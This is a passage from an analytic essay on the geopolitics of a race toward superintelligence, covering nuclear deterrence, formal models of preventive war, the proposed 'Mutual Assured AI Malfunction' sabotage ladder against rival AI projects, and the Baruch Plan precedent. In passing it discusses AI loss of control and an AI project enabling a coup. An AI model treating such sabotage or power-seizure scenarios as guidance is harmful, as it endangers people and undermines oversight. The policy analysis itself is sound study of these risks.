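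Some Chinese military researchers have also begun to doubt that China's nuclear arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences think that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The studies do not demonstrate that AI can find hidden or mobile missiles, and no official Chinese statement endorses them. But the fear alone may make Beijing less willing to limit its forces.

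Golden Dome may never include interceptors in orbit. Guetlein has said he will not proceed with them if they cost too much, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 have expressed doubts about the programme. Rivals cannot safely wait to find out, because missiles and submarines take years to build. Soviet work on countermeasures to SDI outlasted the American programme, and the same could happen with Golden Dome.

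Some of the response may also be in orbit. On 1 December 2026, after a Reuters report, the Pentagon confirmed that it was "aware of China's recent space weapon test". Reuters' anonymous sources said the test took place in low Earth orbit in late October. One described a weapon that could attack another satellite with a missile or projectile, according to *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The Pentagon has not said what China tested or whether the weapon hit anything. China's embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any test and that Beijing opposes weapons in space, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*.

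If the reports are accurate, the test is hard to reconcile with China's declared policy. It came about six weeks after the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, first acknowledged that the United States had weapons in orbit. But China had launched its system "several months" before the December report, so the test was not necessarily a response to him. There is also no evidence that China designed the system to attack Golden Dome. Still, a weapon that destroys satellites would be a natural counter to a shield that depends on thousands of them, and Soviet planners turned to the same counter in the 1980s. Trump told reporters that the United States also tests weapons in space and is far ahead, which is unlikely to persuade Beijing to stop.

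### What acceptance has depended on

In most of these cases, whether rivals accepted a military lead depended on whether they had the resources to contest it, whether it seemed to threaten their survival, and whether they could retaliate against the leader.

| Rival and period | Could it contest the lead? | Did it think the lead threatened its survival? | Could it retaliate against the leader? | What it did |
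|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1945–49** | Yes, at great cost | Yes | Not against American cities | Built a bomb in four years |
| **China, 1970s to about 2011** | Only slowly | Not much, because relations were good or tolerable | Barely | Kept a small force |
| **Japan and most of western Europe since 1991** | Not cheaply | No | Relied on American protection, except Britain and France | Allied with the leader |
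| **Russia since 2002** | Not at first | Increasingly, according to its leaders | Yes | Protested, then built weapons to evade defences |
| **China since about 2011** | Yes | Increasingly | Doubtful | Doubled its arsenal and built 320 silos |

The size of the lead has mattered less than Wohlforth's argument might suggest. A lead can discourage a challenge for a while, as it did in the 1990s, but poor countries grow richer, and Russia could do more in 2018 than in 2002, when it could do little. Even in 1945, an exhausted Soviet Union challenged the most dramatic lead, the American atomic monopoly.

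Whether rivals accepted a military lead seems to have depended most on whether they believed they would survive under it. Japan and western Europe accept American predominance because they expect the United States to protect them, and China tolerated it while it had a similar but weaker expectation. But this acceptance depends on the leader's intentions, which can change with an election or a crisis, and Britain built its own bomb even though it trusted the United States.

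A secure nuclear deterrent makes a rival less dependent on the leader's goodwill. It has probably made rivals more willing to tolerate American superiority in other fields, because the United States could not conquer them, however far ahead it was in aircraft or computers. It has not made them content, since Russia has plenty of warheads and still resents American power. Russia and China have objected most strongly when they thought the United States might take their deterrent away.

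If a bid for a decisive strategic advantage succeeded, rivals could no longer retaliate, so their survival would depend on the leader's restraint. Of the conditions under which rivals accepted past leads, such a bid could meet only one, a lead too large to contest, and only once the bid had succeeded. Until then the rivals would still have their weapons, time to build more, and a much stronger reason to act than China had in the 1980s. Offers of trade, security or a share in the technology might help, as they have with American allies, but a nuclear-armed rival would have to rely on the leader to keep those promises after the rival had lost the means to enforce them. The Soviet Union did not accept that position in 1945, though it was poorer and weaker than China is now.

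## Preventive attack and sabotage against a state pulling ahead

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead can build up its own forces, as the Soviet Union and China did, or it can attack while the rival is still vulnerable. An attack is hard to explain as a calculated choice, because war destroys much of what both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that two governments that expect a war to end the same way could agree on that result without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. One reason they may fail to agree is the commitment problem.

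### The commitment problem

A rising state may offer generous terms in return for peace, but once it is stronger it can demand new ones, and no authority above states will hold it to the old ones. Its leaders may mean what they promise, but they can't bind their successors or even themselves. The declining state has to compare a war now, which it might win, with a future on whatever terms its rival chooses. Robert Powell, another American political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. If the shift is slow, the rising state can make enough concessions along the way to keep the peace.

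In a simple model in Powell's style, two states divide a prize, such as territory or influence, that yields 1 unit of value per period. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). The declining state would win a war with probability *p* in this period but only *p* − Δ in the next. The winner keeps the prize forever, minus a share *d* that the war destroys.

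If the declining state fights today, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ). If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole prize for one period, which is worth 1. After that the rising state has no reason to give it more than it could win by fighting, which has fallen to (*p* − Δ)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ). War today is therefore the better choice when

(1 − *d*)[*p* − δ(*p* − Δ)] > 1 − δ.

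If *p* = 0.5, Δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total. Fighting today is worth 5 × (1 − *d*), and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (1 − *d*). Fighting today is therefore better than waiting unless war destroys more than about 76 per cent of the prize. The table keeps *p* and δ the same and shows how large the coming shift must be for fighting to be the better choice.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Smallest fall in the chance of winning that makes war pay |
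|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.39 |
| 90% | No fall is large enough |

A faster shift in power leaves the rising state less to offer its rival in exchange for peace. A δ of 0.9 might describe a shift that takes a year. If the same shift took a month, the rising state could offer only a month's benefit from the prize, δ would be about 0.991, and the rival would gain from attacking unless war destroyed more than about 98 per cent of the prize. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce a shift this fast.

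Nuclear weapons push *d* towards 1. If an attack would bring retaliation against the attacker's cities, war would leave almost nothing to win, so it isn't worth fighting even when the coming shift is total. The model understates this effect because it assigns the loser a payoff of zero, and the survivors of a nuclear war would be far worse off than a country that had made concessions. Nuclear weapons also keep Δ small, since a state with a secure second strike can fall far behind in other fields without being at its rival's mercy. A technology that threatened to remove the second strike would make Δ large again while *d* was still close to 1. The threatened government would have a strong motive to stop its rival but no safe way to go to war, so it would look for ways to stop it short of war.

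### Who has attacked whom

American officials considered preventive war soon after 1945. General Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that Washington should threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the US Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for telling a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Truman said publicly that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

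Both superpowers later considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev in Moscow about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one the next month. By 1969 Moscow was more alarmed than Washington. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration let Moscow know it was opposed. The Soviet Union did not attack China, which by then had a small number of nuclear weapons, but the threat probably helped bring Beijing back to border talks.

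Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and finds that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. American aircraft bombed the known sites in the 1991 Gulf War, but UN inspectors later found that much of the programme had survived, and dismantled it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

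The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several scientists, and American bombers struck three sites, including Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. Inspectors then lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By the following spring the United States was at war with Iran.

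None of these targets had nuclear weapons when they were attacked, and neither did Syria when Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. Governments that considered attacking countries with even a few weapons, as Moscow did in 1969, held back. The threat of conventional retaliation can also deter an attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

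The closest thing to an exception is Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025, which destroyed some of the bombers that Russia uses to carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it had already invaded Ukraine, so this shows only that a nuclear power may tolerate such losses in a war already under way.

### Would AI tempt a government to strike?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this theory to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine three scenarios in which a state might go to war over AGI and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

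That counterintuitive finding makes sense given what each attacker could do. A state without AGI would have to attack a nuclear-armed rival with the weapons it already had, based on a forecast. A state that alone had AGI would know the value of its advantage, and it might have new weapons that made an attack less damaging to itself. It would also be the declining state in Powell's sense, since its monopoly would erode as soon as a rival caught up. The best precedent is the American atomic monopoly. The United States let it lapse, but had far fewer means of enforcing it than some people expect AGI to provide.

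The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, argues that the risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables: the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Pressure to attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

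Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that leaders who believe what they are told about how powerful AI may become are more likely to consider an attack, even though telling them seems obviously right. The effect depends on what they come to believe. In the models of the race described earlier, a leader who fears loss of control has a reason to pause, while one who expects a decisive advantage has a reason to race and, according to Burdette and Demelash, to strike. But a government could also attack a rival that it thought was about to lose control of its AI.

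Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that complacency about superintelligence makes preventive war less likely but increases the risk of losing control. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Another RAND paper, whose abstract is reposted in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, finds that uncertainty can make leaders fear the worst, but can also make them unwilling to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

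### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to try to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. They would have reason to do so because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system and endanger everyone if it lost control. If every state knows this, they argue, none will openly bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

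TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument for general readers, applies it to both the United States and its rivals. If Beijing were close to an AI that could improve itself, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and it could expect Xi or Putin to do the same if the United States were close. Russia may have the stronger motive, because it has little hope of building such a system itself.

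The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It calls this pre-emption, though prevention is the better word unless the rival is about to attack. The comparison is also weaker for rivals that have nuclear weapons, since Iran had none with which to retaliate.

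Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney of IAPS gives a more detailed list of steps China could take to slow the United States, and he thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

| Step | What China might do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
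| **Cyberattack** | Corrupt training runs or disable data centres | Developers can go back to a saved copy of the model |
| **Deniable sabotage** | Pay criminals to cut cables or damage power connections | Companies can repair the damage, and investigators may trace it |
| **Assassination** | Kill leading researchers | Others know much of the same work |
| **Conventional missiles** | Destroy data centres and parts of the power grid | It is an open act of war |
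| **Limited nuclear strike** | Destroy AI infrastructure | It invites nuclear retaliation |
| **Nuclear burst at high altitude** | Disable electronics across the country, setting AI back by years | It would harm the whole population and could start a general nuclear war |

The ladder is supposed to make MAIM safer because each step warns the rival and leaves it time to back down. For stability, Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should tie their threats to specific dangers, discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, and let rivals verify what they are doing. They also say governments should avoid hardening their AI projects against attack in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity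 so that rivals could see its work. A company that followed this advice would also be easier for non-state thieves to steal from.

### Knowing when to strike

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out what deterrence needs, beginning with a red line that the deterring state can monitor and the other side cannot avoid crossing. MIRI, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, agrees that states can't be expected to accept unrestricted AI development, but it doubts that MAIM has such a red line. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, developers can't predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its training ends. A foreign government sees less of this than the developers do.

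MIRI also finds the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections the state making the threat doesn't know when to carry it out. That state could avoid the problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but this would look like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which a state crosses when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, and intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rival AI projects. MIRI thinks this red line leaves almost no margin, because it marks the last moment at which anyone could react. Crossing it would also be hard to observe, since a company could keep a few people nominally in charge of ten thousand AIs doing research and claim not to have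 crossed the line.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raise the problem of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without an exact line. They note that American generals have indicated a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tested the limit. This is a good argument for ambiguity but a poor one for MAIM, because if vague American threats protect the power grid, they may also protect American data centres from Chinese sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney make this point with the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

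Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, takes the objection furthest in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He and two colleagues wrote an early critique of MAIM, warning that each side would watch the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous but say the race creates those dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That seems right about the motive for sabotage but less convincing about policy, since a government that had publicly promised to attack would find it harder to wait for better evidence.

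### Whether sabotage would be enough

Even a well-timed attack might only delay the rival. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread among more sites, with different designs and owners. MIRI's author took part in the superintelligence war games *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both projects, but he had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes stopped AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players may take risks that a real government would not.

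Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter a state from pursuing it. Mazarr and his colleagues argued that stopping a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so a determined state might as well carry on. The threat of sabotage works much better when the state has something to gain by holding back. Suppose that being the only state with superintelligence is worth 100 and the attempt costs 1. A state that would otherwise get nothing should try unless sabotage succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. If it could get 50 by holding back, perhaps through a deal that shared the benefits, sabotage would have to succeed only about half the time to deter it.

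Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. A rival that expected attacks on fully automated research might choose slower and safer methods, or move money from research to protection. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage is easier than critics suppose. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney adds that an attacker could succeed without damaging anything by making the other side distrust its own AI. China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and the American armed forces might then hesitate to rely on it.

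Mazarr doubts that conventional weapons could do the rest, because the attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the rival's homeland. But if a handful of sites hold most of the chips for a training run, the attacker needs to hit only those. Wildeford and Delaney expect such attacks to become harder as developers learn to train models across many sites or put data centres underground.

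### Hardening the data centres

Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about whether states should let their computing spread out. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states that valued stability might agree to keep their computing centralised so that rivals could still disable it. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and to promise formally not to attack China's. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence, which held because neither side could win by striking first. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller recommend a similarly resilient AI ecosystem in their Rideout strategy.

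The disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven progress across fields and years of delay before new science becomes usable weapons, so no single moment would let one state impose hegemony. In that case, invulnerable data centres would not frighten rivals. But if a lead could suddenly become decisive, they would leave rivals no way to stop the leader short of general war.

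For the United States and China, Mazarr's approach looks safer as long as both keep a secure second strike, as they probably can for some years. But the transition would be dangerous, because data centres take years to harden and a rival that sees the work begin knows that its chance to attack is disappearing. This is the same commitment problem, but caused by the rising state's protection instead of its weapons. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, reasoned this way about Fordow in 2012, when he warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" beyond which an attack could not succeed. A public American promise not to attack Chinese projects would help only if Beijing believed it.

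The promise would be easier to believe if something enforced it. Delaney discusses an unusual option in which the United States builds a rule into its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He thinks Washington may be unwilling to restrict itself that much. Chinese officials would also need to inspect the model and trust that nobody had kept another copy without the rule.

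Delaney puts the chance that MAIM delays AI by six months or more at about 25 per cent, the product of three estimates: 70 per cent that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, 60 per cent that it then sabotages American AI enough to cause such a delay, and 60 per cent that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's judgements, and small changes in each would shift the total considerably. If all three were 80 per cent, the total would be about 51 per cent.

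### Attacks on data centres so far

MIRI asks why, if the logic of MAIM is sound, states have so far done little beyond export controls to hold back a rival's AI. No government has publicly acknowledged attacking a data centre to stop a rival from building advanced AI. Successful covert sabotage might never become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

Data centres have become targets for other reasons. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia to disable much of the internet. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, interrupting cloud services in the region. Although those sites served businesses and governments, the attacks show that inexpensive drones can put a large commercial data centre out of action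 and that a state at war may consider one an acceptable target. That matters to the Gulf states that are inviting American companies to build AI infrastructure there.

### Taiwan's chip plants

The American AI effort is most exposed in Taiwan, and the TIME article calls American reliance on the island's chips "a glaring vulnerability". A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply without an attack on any data centre in the United States. American export controls already deny China many of the best chips made there, so losing them would hurt China less than the United States, though Chinese industry depends on Taiwan for many other chips. TSMC, which makes them, now produces some advanced chips in Arizona, but not enough to replace the output of its plants in Taiwan.

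*Broken Nest* (2021), an article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip industry if China invaded, so that conquest would be worth less. The threat would deter China by deliberately raising *d*. The proposal assumes that Beijing wants Taiwan largely for its chips, but China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the industry.

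Attacking the chip plants would do little to stop a rival's superintelligence project that was months from completion, because chips already installed would keep running. To make a difference, the attack would have to come years earlier, when the evidence that the rival was close to anything decisive would be weakest.

Taiwan is more likely to matter as the place where a war starts for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. The race could also affect when a war starts. If Chinese leaders thought AI would soon make the island impossible to take, the commitment problem would give them a reason to act early, but they could wait if they expected their position to improve. Mazarr writes that most reports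 on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

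## Securing a lead first or agreeing limits first

If sabotage would only delay a rival and war could destroy both countries, a government needs another way to end the race. Some American writers want the United States and its allies to win a clear lead in AI and then negotiate from strength. Others want Washington and Beijing to agree limits before either is far ahead. Both camps hope to finish with an international arrangement that keeps superintelligence safe, but they disagree about how China would behave in the meantime.

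### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and wants the United States to run a secure national effort to get it first. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says a "healthy lead" would leave "room to maneuver", because Washington could use some of it to make its systems safe. Once Chinese leaders saw that they were going to lose, Washington would offer to leave their government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted rules on safety and on who may build it.

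Dario Amodei of Anthropic called his version an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips away from its adversaries, and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". It would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by taking the bargain than by opposing a stronger coalition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War.

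Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), emphasizes slowing down more. But his rule limits the slowdown to the length of the democracies' lead, so a lead of two or three months would not allow much caution.

A lead used for safety testing is also less useful for bargaining, because China catches up while the United States pauses. If Washington has a twelve-month lead and spends nine months testing its systems, it then negotiates with a lead of three months. Today's lead is about that size and has not persuaded Beijing to accept American terms. The plan works only if the initial lead is very long or if AI is improving so fast by then that a three-month lead is decisive.

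In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing, which are the first four in the table. The plan to win first and negotiate afterwards needs at least three more.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence is feasible soon | Progress slows, and the race has raised tensions for little gain |
| Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage | Rivals keep a secure second strike |
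| A nation's security depends on who wins | The winner's own government or companies abuse the power |
| The rival is racing or soon will be | The rival starts to race only because the leader does |
| The leader can gain a long lead and keep it | Rivals steal or copy the leader's work |
| The leader will spend part of its lead on safety | Officials and companies prefer to press on |
| The rival will hold still and then accept the leader's terms | It attacks, strengthens its nuclear forces or refuses |

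The assumption in the last row is the most demanding because it requires China to stay passive during the months when it has the most to fear.

### What the rival would do in the meantime

Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if the racers' main assumptions are true. Like the supporters of MAIM, they expect that China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it.

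Katzke and Futerman think Washington could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because foreign intelligence agencies can watch its electricity use, building sites, suppliers and staff. Or China might believe it could win, which implies a race so close that neither country has time for safety.

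Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, the American effort speeds up both programmes. If they can't, China loses an easy way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Gathering the work in a few guarded sites would make theft harder, but it would also make an attack easier because there would be fewer targets.

This argument is strongest against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. A Chinese leader who thought this had a one in five chance of being true might protest, spy and build more missiles without risking nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash's finding that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms is consistent with this. Even without a war, the plan could fail because the United States might never get far enough ahead to dictate terms.

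Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive lead may be hard to gain. If AI improves smoothly through a series of numbered levels, a country may have to reach level 30 while its rival is still at level 15 to dominate it, whereas racers seem to imagine that at some point a lead of one level will be enough. The larger gap would be hard to open if each advance costs more than the last and followers can catch up by distillation or theft. When the paper appeared in 2025, analysts generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means being able to withstand the best-resourced states.

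### Whether the leader would use its time for safety

Supporters of securing a lead first make a serious argument that slowing AI down might also slow safety research. Researchers may learn little about controlling superintelligence from weak systems, and stronger systems could do some of the research themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Competitors would also put more of their people and computers into making AI more capable. A supporter could answer that a leader can choose other priorities, so this objection depends on how the leader behaves.

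Their point about stopping is harder to answer. It draws on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a system's capability stays below the level its developer knows how to handle. Tests can show a developer that its next system will cross that line, but this helps only if the developer can then stop, and a race discourages stopping. Much safety research consists of such tests, so racing makes the research less valuable even if it continues at the same pace.

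Katzke and Futerman add that if AI could provide a decisive advantage, loss of control would be more likely. A decisive system would have to defeat other countries' armies and their AI, even AI only slightly less advanced than itself. That suggests a very sudden jump in capability, and control methods that worked before the jump might not work after it.

Making AI do what its owners want would remove only one of the dangers. The owners could still misuse it, a frightened rival could still start a war, and people could still gradually hand over decisions until they no longer governed themselves. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, agreements and changes in public habits, which happen slowly however fast AI advances.

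Aschenbrenner also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. Hegseth's instruction that the armed forces should worry more about moving slowly than about "imperfect alignment" supports their doubt.

An American victory over China would not stop others from pursuing AGI either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of them could afford to train a leading model today, but training costs fall over time. When any one of many groups can act alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for all, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A leader that wanted to prevent this would have to police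 AI development everywhere, including in countries with nuclear weapons.

### Cheating and the authoritarian winner

Critics of agreed limits fear that China would cheat and that a dictatorship would then own the world's most powerful technology. Katzke and Futerman show how a government with that fear could decide to build superintelligence. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence at least as bad as losing control, it will see building as the smaller risk and go ahead.

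By the same numbers, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence anyway to below 10 per cent, which is difficult but does not require certainty. If Washington put its own chance of losing control at 30 per cent, it would do better to hold back even without an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman think that racers exaggerate the problem of cheating because they mistake a trust game for a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, so an agreement could work even with far from perfect inspections. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If that were 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure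 that its rival would hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. After discussing the dangers of a race, they lower the value of mutual racing to 1. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so their conclusion also depends on their doubts about a decisive lead, which make racing alone less attractive. If the value of racing alone fell from 4 to 2.5, the game would become a trust game, and a state should hold back if it were more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. They are uncertain whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each state's choices influence the other's.

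Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear of an authoritarian winner is reasonable, since superintelligence could help a dictatorship stay in power indefinitely. But winning the race might not preserve American democracy either. According to Katzke and Futerman, whichever company, agency or official controlled the system would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States as well as over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier. A race would add to the danger because the project would move fast and in secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to object.

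Despite these risks, Katzke and Futerman would prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China, provided that the United States stayed democratic. But Chinese leaders would decide whether to accept Aschenbrenner's bargain, which faces the commitment problem because they could not enforce the American promise once they had lost the race.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has already tried to negotiate from a monopoly. In March 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Cheating would have been easy to recognise, because any national plant of that kind would have broken the rules and inspectors would not have had to judge whether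 its purpose was peaceful.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three months. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council then blocked it.

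Moscow had several reasons to refuse. Most members of the new authority would probably have sided with Washington, and the authority would have controlled Soviet mines and plants and sent inspectors through a closed country. The United States would still have known how to build bombs after destroying its own, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop learning how. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke and could expect to have a bomb of his own. The US Navy's two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, did not help.

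The history counts against Aschenbrenner's plan but does not refute it. A supporter could object that the American lead of 1946 was not decisive, so Stalin could safely refuse, and that he might have answered differently if the lead had been much larger. But the Soviet Union would have seen such a lead coming and would have had strong reason to prevent it, and a state strong enough to disarm its rival would have less need to offer a fair bargain.

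The failure is also a problem for people who want limits first, since both governments said they wanted to control the bomb and still could not agree. They disagreed largely about who would take the first risk. The United States, which had the bomb, wanted inspections before it disarmed, while the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. Probably the best argument for agreeing limits on superintelligence before anyone builds it is that neither side would have to give one up first. But the United States would still have to give up a smaller advantage in models and chips. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated atomic control.

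A later bargain, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, had more success. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the others agreed not to build any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every country eventually joined. Some, including West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection, and many others had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel faced dangerous enemies, stayed out and built nuclear weapons. Amodei's offer of shared benefits could work with countries like West Germany or Japan, but China's position is much closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1946.

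### Counting missiles and hiding germs

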